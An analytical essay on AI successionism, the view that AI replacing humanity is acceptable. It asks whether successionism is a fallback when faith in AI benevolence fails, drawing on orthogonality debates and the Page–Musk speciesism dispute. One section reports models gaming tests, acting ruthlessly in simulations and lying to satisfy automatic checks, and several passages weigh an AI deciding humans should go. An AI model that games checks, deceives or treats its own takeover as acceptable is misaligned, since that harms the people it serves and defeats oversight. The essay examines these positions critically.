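# AI successionism as a fallback when the benevolence of AI is doubted

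## What successionism is, and what would make it a fallback

AI successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, or good, for artificial intelligence to take humanity's place, even if humans die out. Some of its supporters work on AI and want the industry to build the most advanced systems as fast as it can. The name came into use only around 2024, but the idea is much older.

An invented exchange between two engineers shows how the view can enter an argument about AI safety. One says there is no reason to slow down, because a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would understand right and wrong better than people do and would be kind to them. Her colleague doubts this, because clever people are often cruel and a machine might have goals unrelated to human welfare. She replies that there would still be no reason to slow down, because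 even if machines replaced us, it would be no tragedy, since something more intelligent would carry on where humanity left off.

The engineer has made two separate claims. The first, the **benevolence claim**, is that a sufficiently intelligent AI will treat humans well because it is intelligent. Her colleague's doubt is an informal version of the **orthogonality thesis**, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If that thesis is true, intelligence does not guarantee good conduct, and someone has to work on **alignment**, which means making an AI's goals and conduct fit what humans intend or value. Her second claim, made in reply, is that replacement would be no tragedy. This is successionism, and because it is a claim about value, evidence about how AI systems behave cannot by itself refute it.

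The two claims are still connected. Sigal Samuel, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), reports that successionists think AIs may become our moral superiors, and that it would therefore be wrong to align them with human values. Anyone who reasons this way still has to assume that moral worth comes with intelligence. If the colleague fears that a very capable AI might devote the planet to some worthless project, his doubt counts against this kind of successionism as much as against the benevolence claim. It doesn't count against successionism if he fears only that a morally admirable AI might find better uses for the planet than keeping people on it.

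### Inevitable, acceptable or good

Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes ideologies that present the replacement of humanity as some mixture of "desirable, heroic, or inevitable". People often conflate such attitudes, so it helps to separate the belief that succession is inevitable from the beliefs that it is acceptable and that it is good.

Believing that succession is inevitable does not make someone a successionist, because a person can predict it and dread it. The English writer Samuel Butler did something close to this in "Darwin among the Machines", a half-satirical letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. He predicted that machines would come to rule the world and called on his readers to destroy them. Belief in inevitability also doesn't settle what to do, because people can often delay an inevitable event or influence the form it takes. It can still be used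 to argue for speed. Kulveit quotes Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who wrote that the only real choice about the coming technological revolution is whether to hasten it or to wait for others to start it. That argument, if it works, does not require any judgement on whether humanity's replacement would be a loss.

Someone who finds succession acceptable thinks it would involve no great loss, or none that humans have a duty to prevent, but may not wish for it. One researcher at a large AI company told Samuel over drinks that on the cosmic level he was "okay with it". This attitude removes an objection to building AI fast but gives no reason to build it, so a person who holds it needs another reason, such as curing disease or making a profit.

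Anyone who calls succession good is saying that humans have a reason, and perhaps a duty, to bring it about. The successionists Samuel describes see AI as humanity's rightful heir and want to hand the world over to it. On this view, the case for building AI no longer depends on any benefit to people.

Both acceptance and approval can also be conditional. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, uses the term **worthy successor** for an AI so valuable that humans should prefer that it determine the future instead of them. Someone who would welcome only a worthy successor can consistently oppose a rush to build whatever comes first. Kulveit warns of arguments that blur this difference and compares them to a motte and bailey, in which a speaker holds a bold claim but retreats to a more easily defended one when challenged. The easily defended claim is that some form of succession may one day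 happen and even be desirable. The bolder claim is that the forms of succession likely to occur, if nobody prevents them, are good.

### What would happen to humans

"Taking humanity's place" covers very different outcomes for humans. **Displacement** means that humans lose their leading place to AI, whether or not they survive. **Extinction** means that no biological humans remain.

Displacement is easier to pin down with the definition of control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which is the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Control in this sense has levels, so a society may lose it over smaller matters and keep it over larger ones. The paper also notes that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption may be enough. Displacement in the successionist's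 sense is narrower, since it requires an heir. Above all, a successionist asks humanity to give up setting goals, that is, deciding what the future is for. People could be well fed and healthy and still count as displaced.

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as dying differs from being dead. A person can regard the process as terrible and the state as harmless, or even as an improvement. Torres calls the view that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist **pro-extinctionism**, and notes that the vast majority of those who hold it accept that suffering and involuntary early death would be bad. For example, David Benatar, who argues that existence is a harm, accepts only an extinction in which people stop having children. So it would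 be unfair to assume that every successionist condones mass killing.

However, if the engineer accepts only a peaceful succession, in which humans retire gradually and by consent, she has not answered her colleague's worry that a superintelligence might be unkind, because an unkind AI may not wait for consent. She must either accept a violent or involuntary transition as well, or show that the transition would be gentle, which brings her back to the claim that AI will be benevolent.

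The word "human" is also ambiguous. Torres points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill extend "human" to descendants of comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. On Bostrom's definition, an AI that killed every member of *Homo sapiens* and took over the planet would not have caused human extinction. The same could be true on Greaves and MacAskill's definition if the AI had comparable moral status and counted as a descendant. Two people may therefore agree that humanity must not go extinct but disagree about whether any members of *Homo sapiens* need to survive.

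### Replacement by new systems, or transformation into them

The remaining distinction is where the successors come from, since they might be new AI systems with no human past or former humans. **Transhumanism** is the aim of enhancing humans with technology so that they continue in altered form. Transhumanists hope for much longer lives and greater mental powers, and some hope for mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer. **Posthumanism**, as some advocates of fast AI development use the word, is the view that intelligence should move beyond the human form altogether. Posthumanists of this kind think a mind's **substrate**, the physical material it runs on, such as neurons or silicon, doesn't matter. Preferring humans can then look like **speciesism**, giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon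 Musk of this in 2015. Samuel met both transhumanists and posthumanists at the same New York gathering, and not all of them called themselves successionists.

In October 2026, Torres objected to the label in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, arguing that reporting on successionists gives readers the false impression that nobody else in Silicon Valley wants or expects biological humanity to end. Many people there reject replacement by newly built AI and hope instead for successors who are extensions of themselves. Torres likens such replacement to the release of an invasive species on an island, and describes the dispute as a quarrel within one camp about which kind of extinction is best.

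In the first step of the argument, humans create or become a posthuman species, and in the second, that species replaces humanity. In Torres's terms, people who hold the "replacement view" favour both steps, while those who hold the "coexistence view" favour the new species but expect ordinary humans to live on beside it. Torres does not consider coexistence a serious possibility, because biological humans would have no economic, scientific or political role in a world run by superior beings, and would consume resources that those beings could use. On this account, there would be no reason to keep humans.

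Torres's examples show that much of the case is inference. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that people must merge with machines to survive, and Torres reports that he signed up with a company to have his brain digitised after death. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that digital human minds might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations", though he adds that this carries risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out. Torres also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning that AI will kill everyone, as wondering whether humans are too sad to keep around. That remark is more directly about whether humanity should continue, but it is weaker evidence than a stated position because it is only a question.

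The claim that humans will disappear if posthumans rule is a forecast, and it may be a good one, but it does not show that people who reject it want humans to disappear. Altman in fact wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools that elevate people, "not entities to replace them". Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, takes this as an attempt to calm fears about layoffs. If that is right, Altman was talking about jobs, and we can infer little from the statement about his hopes for the species.

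Others have challenged the wider framework behind the objection. Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a family of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism (using evidence and reason to do as much good as possible) and longtermism (the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics). In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, which predates the October article, Ozy Brennan accepts that these groups share assumptions that outsiders tend to miss. But Brennan argues that Torres wrongly treats anyone who believes one of the ideas as believing all of them, when many effective altruists, for instance, worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

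Torres is nevertheless right that the two kinds of successor need separate names. At the engineers' lunch, the first engineer could have answered her colleague's doubt by saying that people will merge with the machines and so have nothing to fear from them. That reply would also leave her free to build AI fast, but she would be claiming that humans will continue in some form, which is different from successionism and needs different evidence.

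### Earlier statements and effective accelerationism

Successionism predates present-day worries about AI safety. Butler pictured machines as humanity's successors in 1863, although he urged resistance. Hans Moravec, a roboticist whose book *Mind Children* appeared in 1988, was far more welcoming. In a passage that Kulveit quotes, he says that he is less alarmed than many because he considers future machines our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form". The phrase combines replacement and transformation, since the machines are new but Moravec counts them as us. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in a 1994 *Scientific American* article that robots would inherit the Earth and that they would be our children.

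The best-known movement to take up the idea in recent years is **effective accelerationism**, or e/acc, which favours the fastest possible technological progress, above all in AI. It began online in 2022, when four pseudonymous authors published a newsletter setting out its principles. In December 2023, *Forbes* identified one of them, "Beff Jezos", as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The movement's name plays on effective altruism, many of whose members want AI companies to proceed with caution. E/acc's supporters generally oppose regulation of AI and want civilisation to expand and use ever more energy. Vox quotes Verdon as writing that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The investor Marc Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put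 the label in his social media profile. Using the label is weak evidence of successionism, because the movement also attracts people who mainly want less government. Within the movement, indifference to the human form exists alongside a tendency to regard the danger of extinction from AI as negligible.

### What would make it a fallback

A **fallback** is a position that someone adopts after an earlier one is challenged, and that supports the same practical conclusion. Successionism is a fallback only if the person first used the benevolence claim to argue for building AI fast, and that claim was then challenged or the person came to doubt it. The person must then begin to argue that replacement would be acceptable or good, still in favour of building AI fast. Someone who becomes a successionist but calls for a slower pace, so as to get a better successor, does not fit the definition because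 their practical conclusion has also changed.

Some advocates may think both that a superintelligence will probably be kind and that its takeover would be no disaster if it were not. These views are consistent, just as a defence lawyer can argue that her client was not at the scene and that, if he was, he acted in self-defence. These advocates may state the first view in public and mention the second only when pressed, because most listeners find it repellent.

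Someone who has long believed that intelligence should pass to machines does not need the claim that AI will be benevolent, and may add it later to reassure an audience. Successionism is then not a fallback, even if the person argues for benevolence first and successionism second in a particular debate.

Someone who heard only the engineers' conversation at lunch would know the order in which the first engineer said things, but not the order in which she came to believe them. Telling a fallback from the alternatives requires dated statements from before the challenge, preferably ones in which the speaker explains why humans would be safe and treats their survival as important. An earlier remark in favour of machine successors would count against a fallback, while silence on the subject would leave the question open.

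A fallback also differs from the motte and bailey that Kulveit describes, in which the speaker retreats to a weaker claim that is easier to defend, then returns to the stronger one when the critic has gone. Successionism is no weaker than the benevolence claim, and most people would find it much harder to accept. But the advocate can defend it without relying on the disputed prediction about how AI will behave.

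Evidence that someone adopted successionism as a fallback would show that their conclusion had not depended on the benevolence claim. A critic could then reasonably ask what evidence, if any, would lead that person to favour a slower pace. It would not show that successionism is false, since people find good arguments late, and sometimes under pressure. Any such finding has to start with the benevolence claim and who relied on it, because successionism cannot be a fallback for someone who never did.

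## The first claim: a more intelligent AI will be kinder

People give different reasons for the benevolence claim. Some think that a more intelligent AI will discover moral truth and act on it. Others think that cooperation and markets reward AI that treats people well, or that minds trained on human culture will absorb human concern for others. Only the first reason makes kindness a result of intelligence itself. In the other two, kindness comes from incentives or from something like upbringing, though intelligence helps an AI to see that cooperation benefits it or to learn more from what people have written. Evidence against one reason may therefore not count against the others.

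### Discovering moral truth

Humans seem to have learned some of their morality by reasoning. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that over history people have extended compassion from their family and tribe to other nations and races. If they did so partly by reasoning, a being that reasons much better might extend compassion further. By the time an AI was able to threaten humans, it might also be kind enough not to.

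Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, sets out what this argument needs, although he does not accept it himself:

- Moral claims can be true or false, and reason can discover which they are.
- The true ones are good for humans if AIs apply them.
- AIs that know about morality will act on it and not on other considerations.

Philosophers have names for parts of this. Moral realism is the view that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. Moral internalism, in its strong form, is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in the field accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists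 are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue instead from the definition of superintelligence. A superintelligence, they say, would surpass humans in ethics as well as in other domains, so it should see that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and adopt a better goal. They accuse people who warn about extinction of using "intelligence" in two senses. These people mean general ability when they say that AI will escape human control, but only skill at achieving goals when they say that it could have any goal.

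Peter Railton, another philosopher whom Dung discusses, makes a more modest suggestion. Learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to the moral features of a situation may depend on each other, so a system could not easily lose the second ability without damaging the first. Railton concludes that good moral abilities might develop by default, but he does not claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible. His suggestion is easier to defend than the "Superwisdom Thesis" in *A Critique of MIRI's "The Problem"* (2025), according to which an AI that repeatedly improves itself necessarily becomes wise. A single possible exception would refute that thesis but not Railton's suggestion.

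### Cooperation and markets

The argument from cooperation does not assume that moral facts exist. Even selfish agents help one another when they expect to meet again or have a reputation to protect. Customers want AI that is honest and useful, so companies have a reason to train it to be both. Some supporters of effective accelerationism expect this market incentive to produce "alignment by default", meaning that AI will turn out well without any special effort to align it.

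In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, David Dalrymple argues that economic pressure now favours alignment because misaligned products don't sell. Dalrymple, who until recently directed a British public research programme on AI safety, used to put the chance of catastrophe above 70% and now puts it below 5%.

Markets can reward good conduct only if buyers can tell it from an imitation and the people harmed by bad conduct can hold somebody accountable. Hendrycks doubts that competition favors good conduct. One company might tell its AI not to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its AI only not to get caught. The rival's AI has more options and will sometimes do better as a result, so others may copy it.

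Hendrycks argues that reciprocity makes sense only while AIs can benefit from people, and he compares our position to that of ravens, with whom humans rarely cooperate. Advanced AIs might cooperate very well with one another and leave humans out. We could not appeal to kinship either, since we are more closely related to cows than to AIs.

The market argument therefore applies much better to the AI that companies sell today than to a superintelligence. Its defenders could reply that markets need to shape an AI's values only while humans still have purchasing power, because an AI that already cares about people when that power ends will try to keep caring about them. This reply is reasonable only if the pressure to sell has made the AI care about people. An AI that has merely learned to behave as customers like would have no such concern to preserve once customers no longer matter.

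### Learning from human culture

In 2012 Bostrom warned that an AI could be less like us than a space alien, because an alien would at least have evolved. Today's language models are a partial exception because they learn from huge amounts of human writing, much of it about what people owe one another.

Dalrymple thinks language models have an internal axis that runs from good to evil, and that training on human writing leaves them slightly on the good side. He thinks further training on written principles can then move them further towards good. He draws on research into "emergent misalignment", in which researchers trained models to misbehave in one narrow way and the models began to misbehave in unrelated ways too. If bad habits spread like this, good ones may as well. But the same research shows how easily training can move a model away from its starting point.

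The argument assumes that human writing leans towards kindness, that a model adopts that kindness rather than just learning to describe it, and that the kindness survives later training. Each assumption is open to doubt. Human culture also contains a long record of powerful groups mistreating weaker ones and animals. Bostrom advised caution even about an AI copied from a human brain, because its values could be corrupted during the copying or afterwards, and a model trained on text preserves much less of a human mind than such a copy would.

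It is also hard to tell an AI's real concern from imitation. Fable 5, an AI model that wrote an introduction to the interview with Dalrymple, noted this difficulty in its own case. It agreed with him, which one would expect either if models have grasped something real about goodness or if they reflect what wise-sounding people approve of.

Dalrymple's is the most complete recent case because it combines all three arguments. He argues that human culture supplies a good starting point, markets favour the models that build on it, and reflection leads from there towards what is truly good. He needs to claim only that the systems companies are now building will probably be kind, not that every possible intelligence would be. However, he still relies on moral realism, which he describes as his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

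### Why knowing what is right need not motivate

The standard objection to the argument from moral truth is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which an AI could use just as well to count the grains of sand on a beach as to cure a disease.

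*Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, describes the "motivating belief objection". According to this objection, if some true beliefs necessarily motivate anyone who holds them, and more intelligent beings hold more true beliefs, then a superintelligence must have certain goals. *The Domain of Orthogonality* concludes that moral truths of this sort would rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph.

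Bostrom can appeal to David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Even if Hume is wrong and a moral belief can motivate an AI by itself, a stronger desire might still override it. An AI might also be extremely good at planning without ever acquiring moral beliefs, or have a mind so alien that nothing in it works like our beliefs and desires.

Dung separates the ability to answer moral questions from the wish to act on the answers. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and care only about paperclips. Philosophers call a person who makes moral judgements without being moved by them an amoralist, and psychopaths may be real examples. Strong internalists deny that an amoralist who says "killing is wrong" sincerely judges it to be wrong, since a sincere judgement would carry some motivation. But this is a claim about what counts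 as a moral judgement, and it does not predict whether an AI that calls killing wrong will refrain from killing.

Müller and Cannon would reply that a superintelligence could reconsider its goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that it could, but asks what standard it would use. An AI whose goal is to have more paperclips will judge a new goal by whether adopting it would lead to more paperclips, and usually it would not. He imagines an exception in which a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain a mountain of paperclips if it does. The first AI then changes its goal for the sake of paperclips.

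*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses cases of this type to argue against a strong form of the thesis, which holds that almost any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence in any environment. The cases don't refute the weaker claim that almost every such combination can exist in at least one environment. They also offer little reassurance, because how the AI's goals change depends on what the more powerful agent wants.

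Humans seem to revise their deepest aims, so a superintelligence might too. Dung suggests that our final goals may actually be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which we don't revise. He also points to reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Researchers can train systems to excel at earning almost any reward, including pointless ones, and some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this earned points. Dung leaves open whether the same holds for the very broad abilities of a superintelligence. If it does not, Railton may be right that such abilities bring some goals with them.

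Häggström makes a larger concession, admitting that his argument is somewhat circular because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal, such as making paperclips, which is exactly what his opponents deny. He also reports a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, that an AI's goals might drift until they settle at one of a limited number of end points. Alignment would then mean starting the AI close enough to a good one. Dalrymple's optimism rests on a similar idea, but he thinks human culture has already put AI close enough.

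The orthogonality thesis is also only a claim about which minds are possible. It does not show that companies are likely to build an unkind one, and it is consistent with nine out of ten realistic designs being kind. But someone who expects those odds needs evidence about how companies train AI, and can no longer argue that intelligence alone will make an AI kind.

### The conduct of models in 2026

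Dalrymple is optimistic, but his account of recent models does not suggest that good conduct rises reliably with capability. He thinks Anthropic's Claude models went in the wrong direction with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 before Fable 5 put them back on track. In business simulations run by Andon Labs, Claude was ruthless where OpenAI's GPT played fair, and he blames a training technique that taught Claude to regard tests as games. He also calls o3, an earlier OpenAI model, a pathological liar, and attributes this to training that rewarded it for satisfying automatic checks. If he is right, conduct depends heavily on how a company trains a model, and greater intelligence does not correct bad training by itself. Even good conduct would be weak evidence of benevolence, because a model that stays within its authorised scope may only be obedient, and so might carry out a cruel order. A benevolent model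 might exceed its authority to help someone. Dalrymple's evidence that models are becoming wise would be more relevant, but it comes largely from his own conversations with them, and he says he cannot transfer it to anyone else.

### If a superintelligence decides that humans should go

Suppose the argument from moral truth is correct, except that the true morality is not good for humans. Hendrycks gives the example of an AI that accepts utilitarianism, here the view that one should maximise the total pleasure of all sentient beings. It might conclude that humans take up too much space and energy, and that replacing them with AIs would produce more pleasure. Bostrom has discussed a more extreme case, in which an AI turns all the matter it can reach into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains yield far less, so the AI would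 convert their matter too, and if this kind of utilitarianism were true, it would be right to do so.

If a superintelligence concludes that humanity should go extinct, anyone who trusts it to know what is good must either defer to it, which makes them a successionist, or insist that it is mistaken and give up the trust their optimism depended on. Dung rejects the benevolence claim but accepts the first option in a footnote, writing that if human extinction really were morally good, we probably ought not to resist a moral superintelligence that caused it.

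Yudkowsky once argued this way himself. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, on the site Read the Sequences, he reconstructs the views he held in 1997, warning that his memory may be unreliable. He then believed that a superintelligence would be moral. He took the objection that it would wipe out humanity to imply that either this was the right thing to do or nothing was right, in which case there could be no moral objection to building it. He concluded that people should build it as fast as possible. He later decided that he had confused what people mean by "right" with a reason that would compel any mind.

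The young Yudkowsky's willingness to accept human extinction was part of his argument for the benevolence of AI from the beginning. He did not adopt successionism after losing faith in that benevolence. Others who believe that intelligence leads to moral truth may have the same commitment without having noticed it, and a critic who asks them about extinction may only be revealing it.

One way to resist the choice is to accept the AI's moral verdict but deny that humans must sacrifice everything to it. Bostrom proposed letting an AI convert almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium while setting aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals. This would give up very little value by the AI's own standard, since a hundred billion galaxies would remain. But people could insist on it only if they still had some control over what the AI valued.

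Another option is to treat the verdict as evidence about the AI. Suppose someone is 90% sure that an AI is morally wise, and thinks a wise AI would have a 1% chance of recommending extinction and a faulty one a 20% chance. If the AI then recommends extinction, the probability that it is wise falls to about 31%. No longer trusting the AI at that point would be an ordinary response to surprising evidence, and would be consistent with having trusted it before.

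The deference argument applies only to people who expect AI to discover moral truth. Someone who relied on markets, and then learned that an AI wanted humans gone, would have made a bad forecast and would need some other reason to welcome the result. Dalrymple thinks it is inevitable, and not necessarily bad, that biological humans will gradually lose power. But he also predicts that AI will be good, so he has not given up that belief in favor of accepting the loss of power.

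### How valuing the successor weakens the case for delay

An advocate can also accept that AI may be unkind and say that its takeover would still be worth a good deal. A calculation with invented figures shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a future with a kind AI is worth 1 and a future with an unkind successor is worth *s*. If companies build superintelligence now, it has a 0.6 chance of being kind. If they delay to work on alignment, that chance rises to 0.9, but the delay loses benefits worth 0.02.

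Building now is worth 0.6 + 0.4*s*. Delay is worth 0.9 + 0.1*s*, minus the 0.02 lost by waiting. Delay is therefore better if 0.3(1 − *s*) is more than 0.02, so *s* must be below about 0.93.

| Value of an unkind successor (*s*) | Build now | Delay, before cost | Gain from delay | Gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.995 | 0.015 | −0.005 |

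In every row, the chance that the AI will be unkind is 40% without the delay and 10% with it. Someone who moves from the top row to the bottom one no longer thinks much would be lost if the AI were unkind, but has given no reason to think that AI will be any safer.

The figures also show that an unkind successor would have to be almost as good as a kind AI to justify haste. It is not enough for the advocate to show that such a successor would have some value, which is itself disputed. At *s* = 0.5, which is generous to an AI that may have killed everyone, delay is still clearly better. Hendrycks argues that even people who hope for an intergalactic civilisation would lose at most a few galaxies a year by going slower, which is negligible beside the risk of ruining the whole future. If the loss from delay were 0.001 instead of 0.02, an unkind successor would have to be worth more than about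 0.997 to justify haste.

An advocate can oppose delay without valuing succession at all. If delay raised the chance of kindness only from 0.60 to 0.61, it could gain no more than 0.01 and would not be worth 0.02 even at *s* = 0. This advocate and the critic disagree about what alignment research can achieve, and results from that research could show which of them is right. Disputes about AI and extinction are usually of this kind. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast and found that guests differed on existential risk mainly over causes and forecasts. An advocate who answers doubts about benevolence by raising *s* turns the dispute into one about values.

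## Larry Page's charge of speciesism and the case for preferring humans

In 2015 Larry Page, who then ran Google, called Elon Musk a speciesist during an argument about AI. Musk worried that digital minds would harm humans. Page replied that Musk was wrong to favour humans over digital minds. Page appears never to have publicly confirmed or denied the exchange, and the people who have described it disagree about what he said and about the year.

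### Accounts of the dispute

The fullest eyewitness account is in *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark (2017). It describes a party that Musk and his then wife, Talulah Riley, gave in Napa Valley, California, on 18 July 2015. Page and Musk argued about AI into the early hours while a growing circle of guests listened. Page defended a position Tegmark calls "digital utopianism". He saw digital life as a natural and desirable stage in the evolution of the cosmos, and thought things would almost certainly turn out well if people left digital minds free. He believed that life should spread through the galaxy and that only digital life could do it. He worried that "AI paranoia" would delay this future, or that the military would take control of AI.

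Musk kept pressing Page for details, including why he was so sure that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. According to Tegmark, Page at times called Musk "specieist" for treating some forms of life as inferior just because they were made of silicon rather than carbon.

Journalists have published other versions. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk (September 2023) places the argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. Business Insider (2023), relaying *The New York Times*, places it at his 44th birthday celebration in 2015, at a Napa Valley resort. That fits Tegmark's date if the party was held about three weeks after his birthday. Either Isaacson has the year wrong or the two men had the argument more than once. In the *Times* version, Page also predicted that humans would eventually merge with machines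 and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best one won.

Musk told the story under oath on 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports Musk's testimony that at a meeting in 2015 Page predicted a utopia, and called Musk a "specieist" when he worried that Page was not taking the risks seriously. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* reports that Musk also testified that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page "said that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives".

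Tegmark reports a similar question but not that answer. The version with the answer is also the one that helped Musk most in court, where he was trying to show that he had founded OpenAI to protect humanity from people like Page. The jury rejected his lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict is not evidence either way about what Page said eleven years earlier.

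Although it is a paraphrase from memory, Tegmark's account deserves more weight because he published it seven years before Musk sued. He was not neutral, since Musk had pledged money for an AI safety research programme run by an institute Tegmark co-founded. But he writes warmly about Page, whom he thinks history may remember as the most influential person who ever lived.

Business Insider's suggestion that the argument ended the friendship is also uncertain. Musk testified that Page stopped speaking to him after he recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever from Google. In 2016, Fortune still listed the two men among business leaders who were close friends (Fortune, 2023).

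### Whether Page moved from one claim to the other

Page seems to have believed that night both that digital life is desirable and that the outcome would be good. In Tegmark's account, he presents the two as a single position. Musk's testimony, taken alone, makes Page appear to fall back on successionism, because he predicts a utopia and then, when Musk asks what happens if AI kills everyone, says that this would be fine. Nobody has produced an earlier statement in which Page relied on the good outcome alone.

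We can also doubt whether Page was making the benevolence claim. A "good" outcome could mean good for humans, or good for the universe whether or not humans survive. Tegmark probably meant the first, because in his book he sorts opinions about AI by whether people expect it to be good for humanity, and he describes digital utopians as virtually certain that it will be. But the reason he attributes to Page is that people should leave digital minds free, and he does not report Page as saying that intelligence makes a mind kind.

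If the *Times* is right that Page expected humans to merge with machines, he may have thought humans would continue in an altered form. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that such a merger will not happen by default. He notes that surgeons could implant swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program working alone, but today the human adds nothing. Alexander expects that humans will also add nothing to AI in general by the time anyone can merge a brain with it. If he is right, both hybrids and ordinary humans would lose a competition that the best intelligence wins.

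### The argument against preferring humans

Page's accusation comes from the debate about animals. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and Peter Singer made it widely known. Singer holds that we should give equal weight to similar interests, whoever has them, so a pig's pain matters as much as a similar pain in a person. Applied to AI, the argument has four steps:

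1. The weight of a being's interests depends on what they are, for example how much it can suffer or what it hopes to do, and not on its species.
2. A mind's substrate matters no more than its species.
3. Some digital minds could have interests as weighty as those of humans.
4. Anyone who gives those interests less weight merely because the mind is digital is therefore prejudiced, much as a racist is.

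The first two steps are plausible. Suppose a woman learns that her oldest friend has always had a silicon brain that works just like a human brain and gives him the same feelings. She would be surprised, but she would hardly conclude that his pain had never mattered.

The third step depends on whether a digital mind can have experiences. At dinner on the night of the argument, Page told Tegmark that the question of whether machines would be conscious was a red herring. He may have meant only that an AI's effect on people doesn't depend on what it feels. Tegmark makes the same point using the example of a heat-seeking missile, which is dangerous whether or not it feels anything.

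Consciousness does matter to the accusation of speciesism. On Singer's view, a system that feels nothing has no interests, so nobody can be prejudiced against it. Preferring a human to such a system would be no more speciesist than preferring a human to a thermostat. To accuse Musk of prejudice against digital minds in general, Page would have to assume that some of them would be conscious.

### From equal weight to replacement

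Even if all four steps are correct, it doesn't follow that anyone may replace humans with AI. We already accept that other people's interests matter as much as our own, and nobody infers that a large, happy family may kill a small, gloomy one and take its house. The gloomy family's interest in staying alive counts too, and they don't lose their right to life because others would enjoy the house more.

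A successionist could defend replacement as acceptable by adding the utilitarian rule that total welfare should be as high as possible, but even this rule often favours keeping humans. Suppose there are 8 billion humans and 80 billion AIs, each with one unit of welfare. The total is 88 billion units if both survive and 80 billion if only the AIs do. Removing the humans would raise the total only if the resources they use could support more than 8 billion extra units of AI welfare.

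An efficient enough AI might meet that condition. But the same rule would let us kill people to make room for happier people, and many reject it for that reason. They are not speciesists, because they reject it even when everyone involved is human.

The AIs that would take our place also don't exist yet. Many philosophers think we cannot wrong someone by failing to create them, although others think creating a happy being is good in itself. If the first group is right, delaying AI does not discriminate against any digital mind. Page, in Tegmark's account, objected both to stopping digital minds and to enslaving them. A company that builds a conscious AI and forces it to work may have enslaved it, so the charge of speciesism is much stronger against that company than against an engineer who decides not to build one.

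Some successionists would reply that AI should inherit the future because it will be more intelligent. The case against speciesism does not support this. Singer argues that greater intelligence does not entitle one person to exploit another, so it can't entitle humans to exploit animals. By the same reasoning, it would not entitle a superintelligence to get rid of humans. Ranking minds by intelligence would also mean ranking more intelligent people above others.

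A successionist could argue instead that AIs would have deeper or more intense experiences than ours. That would fit Singer's principle, because stronger interests count for more. But the argument would need evidence that AIs have such experiences, and high intelligence alone is not enough.

Page also called digital life natural. Hendrycks objects that evolution doesn't work for the good of a species and has often produced results bad for humans. If so, we have no reason to welcome something just because it is the next step in evolution.

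Calling Musk a speciesist also doesn't answer his question of why digital life would not destroy everything people care about. Someone who thinks an AI's interests matter exactly as much as a human's could ask the same question, because billions of people would die if the answer were wrong.

### Preferring one's own kind

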